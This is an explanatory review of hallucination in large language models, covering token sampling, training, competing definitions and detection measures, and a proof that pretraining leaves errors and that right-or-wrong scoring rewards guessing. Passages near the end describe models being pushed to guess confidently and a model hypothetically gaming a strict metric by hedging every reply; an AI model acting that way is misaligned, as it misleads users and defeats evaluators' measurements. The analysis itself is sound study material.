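# Hallucination in large language models: what it is, why it is hard to detect and explain, and what fixed answer sets gain and lose

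## How language models and answer-selection systems produce answers

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is roughly a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact, though researchers define the word in several incompatible ways. A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to other text, called the prompt; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. In an example from *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a user asks who first travelled to Mars, and the model answers that Sarah Collins did, in 2022. The answer is short, specific and grammatical, but it is false because nobody has been to Mars.

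A program that can only pick from replies people wrote in advance cannot produce the name Sarah Collins unless someone included it in one of those replies. It can still fail, but its failures differ from a language model's because the words in its answers come from a different source.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a plain-language guide for researchers. Until recently, models tended to miscount the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters.

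Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is". "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one, and "Paris" a much lower one still. Bonn presumably ranks above Paris because it was the seat of the West German government and many old texts call it the capital. The probability therefore measures how well a word continues the text, and it reflects truth only to the extent that true continuations are also common.

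The program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, writes the probability of a complete sequence as a product of these single steps:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Every factor depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced. A wrong name in the first half of a sentence is part of the input for the second half.

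The picking step usually involves chance and is called sampling. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the whole vocabulary has three words. The model gives each word a raw score $z_i$, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: $p_i = e^{z_i/\tau}/\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}$. The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which the operator chooses.

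| Candidate next word | Raw score | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| ball | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

At temperature 1 the program draws "cat" about two times in three and "car" about one time in ten. Lower temperatures favour the leader, higher ones give the stragglers a better chance. (Krishnamurthy prints roughly 0.90 and 0.46 for "cat" at temperatures 0.5 and 2; the formula gives the 0.86 and 0.50 in the table.)

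An operator can also turn off random selection so that the model always takes the most probable token. This makes the output repeatable, but not necessarily correct. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller, 2026) argues that this rule minimises the probability of error, provided the model's probabilities are good estimates. This condition matters because a model that ranks the wrong river above the right one will name the wrong river every time.

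Fingscheidt and colleagues asked a small, compressed Llama 3 model which river flows through Braunschweig, Germany (it's the Oker), and varied a cut-off that removes improbable tokens before one is drawn at random. With no cut-off, the model answered "Ocker", which is not a river. With a mild cut-off, it answered the Oste, a real river in the region. With a strict one, it named the Oder and then, in the same sentence, denied that the Oder flows through Braunschweig. Fingscheidt and colleagues take the last reply as a trend towards truthfulness, but they report only one reply per setting, which is too few to separate the setting's effect from chance. The example more safely shows that one unchanged model produced a misspelling and two wrong rivers, all in the same confident phrasing.

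### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn input into output. Developers first set the weights by pretraining. The model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and at each position the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. On the table's figures for temperature 1, the penalty is 0.42 if the text continues with "cat" and 1.42 if it continues with "ball". The procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a popular myth counts the same as an accurate sentence. Alansari and Luqman give the belief that Edison alone invented the light bulb as an example of an error that models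 pick up this way. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and may well continue a question with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with examples of instructions and good replies. The early model InstructGPT used about 13,000, as Barolo notes, and many modern systems use millions. Next, people rank alternative replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the training procedure shifts the first model's probabilities towards replies that score well. For mathematics and code, a checking program can replace the human judges. Krishnamurthy expects post-training to make a model more truthful, because annotators mark down unsupported claims. Alansari and Luqman warn that it can also push a model to give definite answers where it lacks the knowledge. Both works are reviews that infer these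 effects from how the training works, and the same model could easily show both.

### What the weights store and what the context supplies

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses "parametric knowledge" for what a model learned in training and stores in its weights, and "contextual knowledge" for what the prompt supplies. The context is everything the model can take into account while it writes, including instructions, the conversation so far, and any added documents.

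A model's weights and its prompt can disagree, most obviously when the world changes. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model whose training data stopped before that match still has Argentina in its weights. An operator can add a sentence about the final to the prompt, but the model may still answer from its weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on this, using prompts that first state a falsehood, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then ask for the fact. Across 47,299 prompts about capitals, the models gave the memorised answer 30% of the time on average. Larger models relied on memory more. Adding a fluent passage of about 120 tokens in support of the falsehood made every model follow the prompt more often.

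The wording of the question can greatly affect how often a model gives a memorised answer instead of one based on its context. In the paper's results, changing only the question template, with the same model and the same false statement, moved the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract gives 80). So there seems to be no single degree to which a given model relies on its context.

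There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The models tested are openly available and have at most 32 billion parameters. Some of the smaller ones followed the context because they had no competing fact stored. Several got every question about book authors wrong even without a conflict. The tests also used planted falsehoods, which are an unusual kind of context. Augenstein reports that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject the context they are given, and that sharp conflicts are rare in documents retrieved by real searches. But her group also found that added context changed models' answers more readily for facts that never change than for facts that do, when the opposite would be preferable.

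### Three designs for one question

Suppose the tourist office in Braunschweig wants a chatbot that can answer the question about the river when a visitor types it in. The office has three broad options.

The office could let a model answer from its weights alone, which is called free generation. The model produces every word of the reply from its next-token probabilities, without consulting a document, and nobody reads the reply before the visitor does. A model used this way will attempt any question, including ones the office never thought of. The mentions of the Oste and the Oder came from free generation.

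Or the office could use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component looks through a collection of documents, such as the town's own web pages, and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt before the question. If one of them states that Braunschweig lies on the Oker, "Oker" becomes a far more probable continuation. When this works, the facts come from the documents, but the model still generates the reply one token at a time, and its weights are unchanged. The search may return a page about a different town, or the model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the passages. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes a consumer-complaints chatbot whose developers instructed the model to reply that it does not know whenever its documents lack the answer, yet the paper still calls hallucination a major concern. Experiments are needed to establish how much retrieval helps in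 practice.

The third option is a fixed answer set. Someone at the office writes a few hundred replies, such as "The Oker flows through Braunschweig", and someone checks them. When a question comes in, the program scores it against the stored replies and returns the best match word for word. A language model may do the matching, but it writes nothing that the visitor sees.

Such a system cannot invent a river, but it can return the wrong entry. If a visitor asks which river flows through Bremen and gets the entry about the Oker, the entry is true but doesn't answer the question. The system can also return an entry that is out of date, and if nobody wrote an entry about parking, it has no answer about parking. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on a digital assistant for civil rights archives, similarly describes systems that match queries to predefined responses as predictable within their scope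 but of little use for questions that nobody anticipated. Coverage is the share of users' questions for which the set holds a suitable answer.

People use the names of these designs loosely. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), an analysis of how European Union law classifies chatbots for patients, describes RAG as retrieving the most relevant answer from a curated, pre-approved repository. A system that passes that answer on unchanged is selecting an answer, whatever its makers call it. The distinction matters in practice in medicine. The analysis found no purely generative model that had obtained classification under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, while Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that retrieves from a controlled database, had been certified to support diagnosis and treatment decisions.

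### Measures

A detector is any procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 hallucinations, and a detector flags 25 answers, 15 of which are hallucinations. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%.

Both figures depend on the threshold, the score an answer must reach before the detector flags it. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound answers score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the hallucination scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83.

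A detector can have a good AUROC but low precision when hallucinations are rare. For example, suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. If 20 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, it flags 16 of them along with 98 sound answers. Its precision is then 14%, so low that people checking the flags by hand will soon stop.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that gives 100 answers at 80% confidence is well calibrated if about 80 are correct and overconfident if 60 are. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes two measures of confidence, the token probabilities and a figure the model states when asked. The token probabilities may be split between wordings of the same answer, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" for a coin toss, so neither wording has the answer's full probability. A stated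 figure avoids that problem, but that figure is also text the model generates.

Abstention means declining to answer. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, declines 30, gets 63 right and gets 7 wrong. Its accuracy is 90% and its error rate 10% if only the questions it answered are counted, but 63% and 7% if all 100 are counted. A comparison that mixes the two methods can make a model that often abstains look far better or far worse than one that rarely does.

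To compute a detector's precision, recall or AUROC, someone must first label each answer as hallucinated or sound. So what counts as a hallucination? Why are hallucinations hard to predict and explain, when the same computation produces a sentence about the Oder and a sentence about the Oker? What do people give up when a system can only choose from a fixed set of answers?

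## What counts as a hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it first had a positive meaning. Researchers there used it for techniques such as super-resolution, in which a program fills in plausible detail that a small photograph lacks. Researchers working on translation and summarization later used it for a fault. Their programs always worked from a source text, so anyone could check the output against the source. Much of the later disagreement about what counts as a hallucination arose because people began asking models questions without supplying a source.

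### Unfaithful to a source

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles. Four came from programs, and the fifth was the journalist's introductory sentence. Three trained annotators marked every stretch of a summary that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if it had at least one word that all three had marked. By this count, 73% to 79% of each program's summaries were hallucinated, as were 77% of the journalists' sentences.

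The annotators tested for support and not for truth. An introductory sentence often carries facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and they counted any such fact as a hallucination, even though the journalist hadn't made it up. Maynez and colleagues call an unsupported addition that is true a "factual hallucination". One example is a summary that gives the year of a London mayoral election as 2016 when the article never gives the year. They then had annotators check the programs' unfaithful summaries using Wikipedia and Google. About one in nine were true for the best program, and about one in thirty for the worst. So lack of support was a fairly good sign of error in a 2020 program's summary, but a very poor one in a journalist's.

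Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count against a program. Maynez and colleagues think it should not, and point to sports reports that background knowledge makes livelier. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise describes true additions as usually beneficial in tasks such as dialogue and false ones as harmful, and recommends that researchers score the two separately. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers remain wary of additions because nobody can check them against the source. The answer seems to depend on the task, since background knowledge doesn't belong in a summary of a patient's file even when it is accurate.

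Both groups divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but they define the two kinds differently. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. They class one program's description of Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor" as intrinsic because the article it was summarizing mentioned both Khan and the office. For Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. In their example, the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 according to the source, so a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The London article neither supported nor contradicted the claim that Khan had been mayor, so that error looks extrinsic under this definition. Later surveys follow Ji and colleagues, which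 makes the 2020 counts of the two kinds hard to compare with newer ones.

Ji and colleagues say the standard definition of hallucination is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Taken literally, this definition has odd results. For example, they count a real person's e-mail address as a hallucination if a model reproduces it from its training data, because the address is not in the source.

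### Questions without a source

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two groups, because a user may ask a question, such as what Thomas Edison invented, without supplying any text for the answer to be faithful to. Factuality hallucinations are claims that conflict with real-world facts or that nobody can verify. Faithfulness hallucinations conflict with what the user supplied or with another part of the same answer.

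| Group | Subtype | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradiction | Edison developed the first practical telephone |
| Factuality | Fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed |
| Faithfulness | Instruction | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model replies that it is Paris |
| Faithfulness | Context | The text puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, and the summary puts it in mountain ranges |
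| Faithfulness | Logic | From 2x = 8 the model concludes that x = 3 |

The scheme is weak as a definition because it covers nearly everything that can go wrong in an answer. The reply about Paris is true, and most people would say that the model failed to follow an instruction rather than hallucinated. The groups also overlap, since the summary about the Nile is wrong about both the world and the text. Alansari and Luqman note that a factuality hallucination can be intrinsic or extrinsic in the older sense, so the new division cuts across the old one instead of replacing it.

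### The training data as the yardstick

In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that this scheme conflates hallucination with factual error. (Ji also led the 2022 survey.) Checking whether an answer is factual requires an outside authority on what is true, but checking for hallucination, they say, requires only the material the model had to work with. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the input or the training data, and they keep the old names for the two types. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data when the input neither supports nor contradicts it.

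In their first example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 this is wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so it isn't a hallucination. In the second, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but still a hallucination because it contradicts the document. In the third, which is an extrinsic hallucination, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, and the model describes its unique collection of novels.

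This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because a model with stale data needs newer data, while a model that describes an imaginary bookshop needs to abstain. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits the distinction to a 2024 paper by Augenstein and others and uses it to choose test sets.

Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contain. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about Wikipedia content, which they assume most developers include, and about invented things, which no training data should contain. Nobody outside the developer can apply the definition to the many questions in between. Bang and colleagues also exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports. The myth that Edison alone invented the light bulb would therefore not count as a hallucination, and neither would the many other myths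 that trillions of tokens of training data must support.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, without reference to the source or the training data. As Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe the reasoning in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, pretraining leaves some errors, which become hallucinations because tests after pretraining mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues' definition is easy to apply wherever the right answer is known, and it suits mathematical proofs, which need only a set of valid answers and a set of errors. However, it doesn't specify how plausible a falsehood has to be.

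### Confident errors and the rewording test

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and counts a response as confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. The definition is based on the reader's position, since "I'm not sure, but maybe the Oder" gives the reader a reason to check the answer and "the Oder" alone doesn't. The paper argues that requiring only plausibility wouldn't usefully separate hallucinations from other errors, because current models almost always write fluently.

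They then divide hallucinations with a test they call re-elicitation, in which they ask the same question in other ways and check whether the right answer ever appears. If it does, the error is a semantic illusion, a term from psychology. For example, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. If the right answer never appears, the error is a confabulation, and Kim and colleagues infer that the model probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it.

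The formal rules apply to one model and one question $Q$ with a known answer. Let $c_0$ be the original prompt, and let $\mathcal{V}(Q)$ be a finite set of other conditions, each of which combines a paraphrase, an instruction and a sampling setting without adding a hint. The model's response under condition $c$ is $r(c)$. If $r(c_0)$ is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question gets exactly one label, with $c$ ranging over $c_0$ and everything in $\mathcal{V}(Q)$:

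- Semantic illusion: $\exists c:\ \text{correct}(r(c))=1$. At least one response is correct.
- Expressed uncertainty: $\forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c))=0$ and $\exists c:\ \text{unc}(r(c))=1$. No response is correct, and at least one admits doubt.
- Confabulation: $\forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c))=0$ and $\text{unc}(r(c))=0$. Every response is wrong and none admits doubt.

Suppose a model answers "the Oder" when asked which river flows through Braunschweig. The correct answer is the Oker. If the model gives that answer when the question is reworded as "Name the river that runs through Braunschweig", the question is labeled a semantic illusion. If the model never answers correctly but replies "I don't know" to at least one rewording, the label is expressed uncertainty. If it names a wrong river every time, whether or not it is the same one, the label is confabulation.

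These labels apply to questions rather than responses, so they don't always fit the definition. In the second case, the model still confidently told the visitor "the Oder", but the question doesn't count as a hallucination because the model expressed doubt elsewhere. A question can also count as a hallucination even though the visitor read nothing false. This happens when the model declines to answer the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, which the rules label a semantic illusion, a type of hallucination.

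The first mismatch affects the numbers a great deal. Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions. They used 30 paraphrases, three instructions that ask for a brief answer, and five sampling settings, which makes 450 combinations. In a second version they added a fourth instruction, which tells the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Using ten paraphrases, they obtained these shares of the questions that the models got wrong:

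| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, none inviting doubt | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one inviting doubt | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Most of the confabulations no longer counted as confabulations once the researchers added the fourth instruction. The models' answers to the original prompts did not change, because the new instruction only added conditions to the test. A confabulation rate therefore means little unless the researchers also list the instructions they tried.

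The labels are reasonably stable when the instructions are fixed. Kim and colleagues compared labels from smaller subsets of their 30 paraphrases with labels from the full pool. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), reached about 0.8 at ten paraphrases, so they recommend ten as the default, with sampling switched off or at a low temperature. Changing the sampling settings had a modest effect on the labels. Llama's responses matched word for word in only 34% of comparisons between settings, but the labels agreed in 85%.

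A model may fail ten paraphrases of a question and still answer another correctly, which would turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion. Further paraphrases can't reverse that change, because one correct answer is enough to rule out a confabulation. Kim and colleagues therefore call the confabulation rate an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. The rate could be a sizeable overestimate. In the typical semantic illusion, Llama answered only 13% of the paraphrases correctly. If paraphrases were independent tries, ten would all fail 25% of the time ($0.87^{10}$) and thirty would all fail 1.5% of the time. Paraphrases resemble one another, so the true figures are probably higher.

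The bound on inaccessible knowledge needs two corrections. First, it should include the questions under "expressed uncertainty", because the models never answered those correctly either. That makes it 38% in the first row of the table and 36% in the second. Second, it should account for lucky guesses. A model that guesses blindly among eight candidates is right about 13% of the time, and a correct guess would get the question labeled a "semantic illusion" even if the model had never stored the answer. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases do not make the right answer more probable, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. However, a model that can narrow a trivia question down to eight candidates must have learned something relevant.

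### What researchers say they mean

Kim and colleagues also audited all 91 papers on text models that had "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a document, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. So only a minority of the papers use Kim and colleagues' own definition, but no other definition has a majority either.

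The four categories don't fit every paper. The audit files *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues argued at length that factual error and hallucination are different. The audit had no category for a definition tied to the training data. The exact percentages are therefore not reliable, but the spread across categories is wide enough that a few misfiled papers wouldn't change the overall result.

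Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. The respondents were volunteers, and "uncertainty" covered both doubt that a model expresses in words and doubt that a researcher estimates, for instance from token probabilities. A respondent could therefore answer yes and still count a hedged falsehood as a hallucination.

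### Five sentences under five definitions

Suppose the tourist office in Braunschweig gives a model this text and asks for a note about Gauss: "Braunschweig lies on the Oker. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss was born there in 1787." The year is a typing error. Gauss was born in 1777 and died in Göttingen in 1855. The table shows which sentences in the model's note would be hallucinations under each definition.

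| Sentence in the note | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gauss died in Göttingen." (true, not in the text) | Yes, extrinsic | No | No | No | No |
| "Gauss was born in 1787." (false, copied from the text) | No | Yes, factuality | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Gauss was born in 1777." (true, contradicts the text) | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, faithfulness | Yes, intrinsic | No | No |
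| "I'm not sure, but Gauss may have died in Berlin." (false, hedged) | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, factuality | Yes, extrinsic | Unclear | No |
| "Gauss died in Berlin." (false, stated as fact) | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, factuality | Yes, extrinsic | Yes | Yes |

Only the last sentence is a hallucination under all five. Some of the other verdicts involve judgement. Bang and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the input, but they also apply the term to content that the input merely fails to support, which would include the sentence about Göttingen. The three surveys and benchmarks in the left-hand columns make no explicit exception for hedging, so the table assumes none. The verdicts on the right assume that someone knows the correct year and place of death. Kim and colleagues would also need to reword the question before they could call the Berlin error a semantic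 illusion or a confabulation.

The choice of definition would change how real systems rank. A program that copied its source word for word would have no hallucinations under the oldest definition, but under the definition of Kalai and colleagues it would have one for every error in the source. Readers can't interpret a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" without knowing which definition it uses.

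Liu and colleagues ask anyone who reports hallucinations to state what counts as the truth (the "reference world"), which part of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output is then a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false by those rules. In their Sherlock Holmes example, a passage says he lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence, but not if the real world does. The same choice determines whether 1777 or 1787 counts as correct in the note about Gauss.

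This is hard to fault as a checklist, but Liu and colleagues' claim that it also absorbs the earlier definitions is less convincing. Under their rules, a claim is true, false or unknown, and an unknown claim is not a hallucination. But an extrinsic hallucination in the older sense is a claim whose truth the source leaves unknown. The scheme could cover such claims by treating the source as complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false. The claim that Gauss died in Göttingen would then count as false, even though he did die there.

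### The quarrel over the word

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Ji and colleagues defend using the term for language models because hallucinated text, like a hallucinated voice, is hard to tell from the real thing. Critics object that a language model perceives nothing, and that the word implies a lapse in a system that otherwise perceives the world correctly. The three most popular replacement terms also have problems.

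"Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that patients, often with brain damage, give to fill gaps in memory, with no intention to deceive. It describes what a model does when it invents a bookshop more closely than "hallucination" does. Kim and colleagues reply that the term fits only errors that stem from missing or unreachable knowledge, because if rewording the prompt brings out the right answer, there was no gap to fill. They keep "hallucination" as the general word and use "confabulation" only for errors that no rewording corrects, a narrower use than most people's.

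In a 2024 study cited by Kim and colleagues, about 40% of the researchers supported the term "fabrication". It avoids the medical analogy of "hallucination", but it suggests deliberate invention and describes some errors badly. For example, a model that moves the source of the Nile to the wrong part of central Africa has garbled a text rather than made something up. Huang and colleagues had also already used "fabrication" for one subtype, claims that nobody can verify.

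The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 for the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The pretraining penalty supports their account of how models work, because it doesn't depend on whether the text is true. But by this definition everything a model writes is bullshit, including "Berlin is the capital of Germany", which comes from the same process as a false answer. The term therefore doesn't help a reader identify the sentences to worry about. Post-training complicates the argument because it rewards at least some answers for being correct. This is no longer plain indifference to truth, though whether it amounts to concern for truth is a philosophical question.

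Liu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to replace "hallucination" because the word is so widely used, and they are probably right. The word matters less than which column of the table above is used. Someone counting "fabrications" or "hallucinations" has to decide whether to count the hedged sentence about Berlin.

### What the strict definition gains and leaves out

The main advantage of Kim and colleagues' definition is that it gives a model credit for expressing doubt. If hedged and confident wrong answers count the same, developers have no reason to prefer the hedged ones, although these are much less likely to mislead someone. The division into semantic illusions and confabulations also seems to reflect a real difference, since semantic illusions proved far easier to correct in a re-test of 14 existing methods. The rewording test also takes little work compared with building a search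 system. In the audit, 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those (11% of all 91) had never checked whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would be enough.

The definition's clearest omission is faithfulness to a source document. Someone who asks for a summary of a lease wants to know what is in the lease, even where the lease is mistaken. One could adapt the definition by taking the correct answer from the document instead of the world, and this would work for a narrow question such as the length of the notice period. Kim and colleagues didn't try this, because they used questions without documents so that a model's stored knowledge would be the only source of the answer. A fifth of the papers in their audit are about unfaithful output, and it's unclear what researchers who study it should do with the new labels.

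Long answers cause a different problem. A one-page biography may contain thirty claims, some right, some wrong and some hedged, but under the rules the whole question gets one label. Liu and colleagues note that anyone testing free text must first split it into separate claims, without turning "probably died in Berlin" into "died in Berlin". The rewording test adds a further step, because a reworded request for a biography produces a different biography with different claims. A researcher would have to turn each claim into its own question and test it ten times, which for thirty claims means checking 300 more responses.

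Fiction doesn't fit either. If someone asks for a ghost story set in Braunschweig and the model puts the town on the Oder, the statement is confident and false, but it may be acceptable in the story. Kim and colleagues avoid the issue by testing only factual questions. Liu and colleagues' approach handles fiction better because the user's request can define the reference world, but someone still has to decide where the invention stops. For example, a historical novel may invent a conversation with Gauss while readers still expect it to place him in the right century.

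A model could score well under the strict definition by beginning every reply with "I'm not sure, but", since it would never produce a confident error, however little it got right. Liu and colleagues make a related point about a program that is supposed to press a button on a web page but has not detected the button. It can honestly report that it is unsure how to proceed, but the form remains unsent. A low hallucination rate under the strict definition is therefore good only if the share of correct answers is also high.

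## Proofs that training on text leaves errors, and that scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model trained only on true text would still produce falsehoods, under assumptions that are fairly mild for a mathematical result. It then argues that developers fail to remove these falsehoods later because the usual tests reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

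### From checking to generating

A language model that answers every prompt with "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites error-free training text. So a proof that errors are unavoidable has to use some fact about how developers train models. Kalai and colleagues use the fact that pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text.

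The proof starts with a finite set of plausible strings, divided into valid strings $V$ and errors $E$. A string may be a sentence or a whole document, and a single falsehood makes it an error. The training text comes from a probability distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability. The base model has its own distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability $\hat p$ gives to strings in $E$.

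Next comes a different task, called Is-It-Valid. Someone tosses a coin. On heads they draw a string from the training distribution, and on tails they pick one of the errors, each with the same chance. The task is to say whether the string is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: compute the probability $\hat p(x)$ that the model gives the string, and label the string valid if this exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. The share of strings that get the wrong label is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The theorem connects the two error rates:

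$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid strings. The last term, $\delta$, covers the strings to which the model gives a probability above the threshold $1/|E|$. It is the difference between their total probability under the model and their share of the training text. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of strings, there are 364 errors for every valid string, and $\delta$ is 0.02. Then the model's error rate is at least $0.20-0.003-0.02$, or about 18%.

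The proof deals separately with the two ways to mislabel a string. Suppose the classifier labels an error valid. The coin toss and the random pick produce this error with probability $1/(2|E|)$, so mislabeling it adds that much to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. But the classifier labels a string valid only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the same error adds more than twice as much to $\text{err}$.

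Now suppose the classifier rejects valid strings that make up 8% of the training text, because the model assigns them low probability. This adds 4 percentage points to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also puts 8% of its probability on strings at or below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid strings, because there are only $|V|$ of them and none gets more than $1/|E|$, so the rest must go to errors.

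One obscure person's birthday is a good test of the formula. There are 365 possible dates, one right and 364 wrong. A model that has never seen the birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365 is wrong 99.726% of the time. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore $1-1/364$, or 99.725%, almost exactly the model's actual error rate.

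The bound would not constrain a model that always replied "I don't know" to this question. The model would put all its probability on a reply that the training text never gives to the question, so $\delta$ would equal 1 and the bound would be below zero.

Pretraining tends to reduce such a mismatch. Suppose the strings above the threshold make up 80% of the training text but get only 70% of the model's probability. Raising all their probabilities slightly by the same factor, then rescaling everything so that the total is still one, would reduce the pretraining penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the penalty falls at a rate of exactly $\delta$, here 0.10. So $\delta$ ends up near zero if the model is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment and training continues until no small change helps. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice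 questions, and less so after post-training.

The theorem therefore applies to base models, and it allows a finished assistant to avoid errors only if its $\delta$ is large. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a program can avoid errors by giving stored answers and declining every other question.

The other assumptions matter less. The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, but real text does, which should make the error rate higher than the bound. The set of strings is assumed to be finite for convenience. A version with prompts assumes that the training data consist of ideal dialogues on the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues admit this is unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold. The bound is uninformative for true-or-false questions, where $|V|/|E|$ is 1, so they prove a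 separate result for multiple choice.

### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

The bound implies a substantial error rate only if Is-It-Valid is hard. It is easy for spelling, which follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, and base models seldom misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's.

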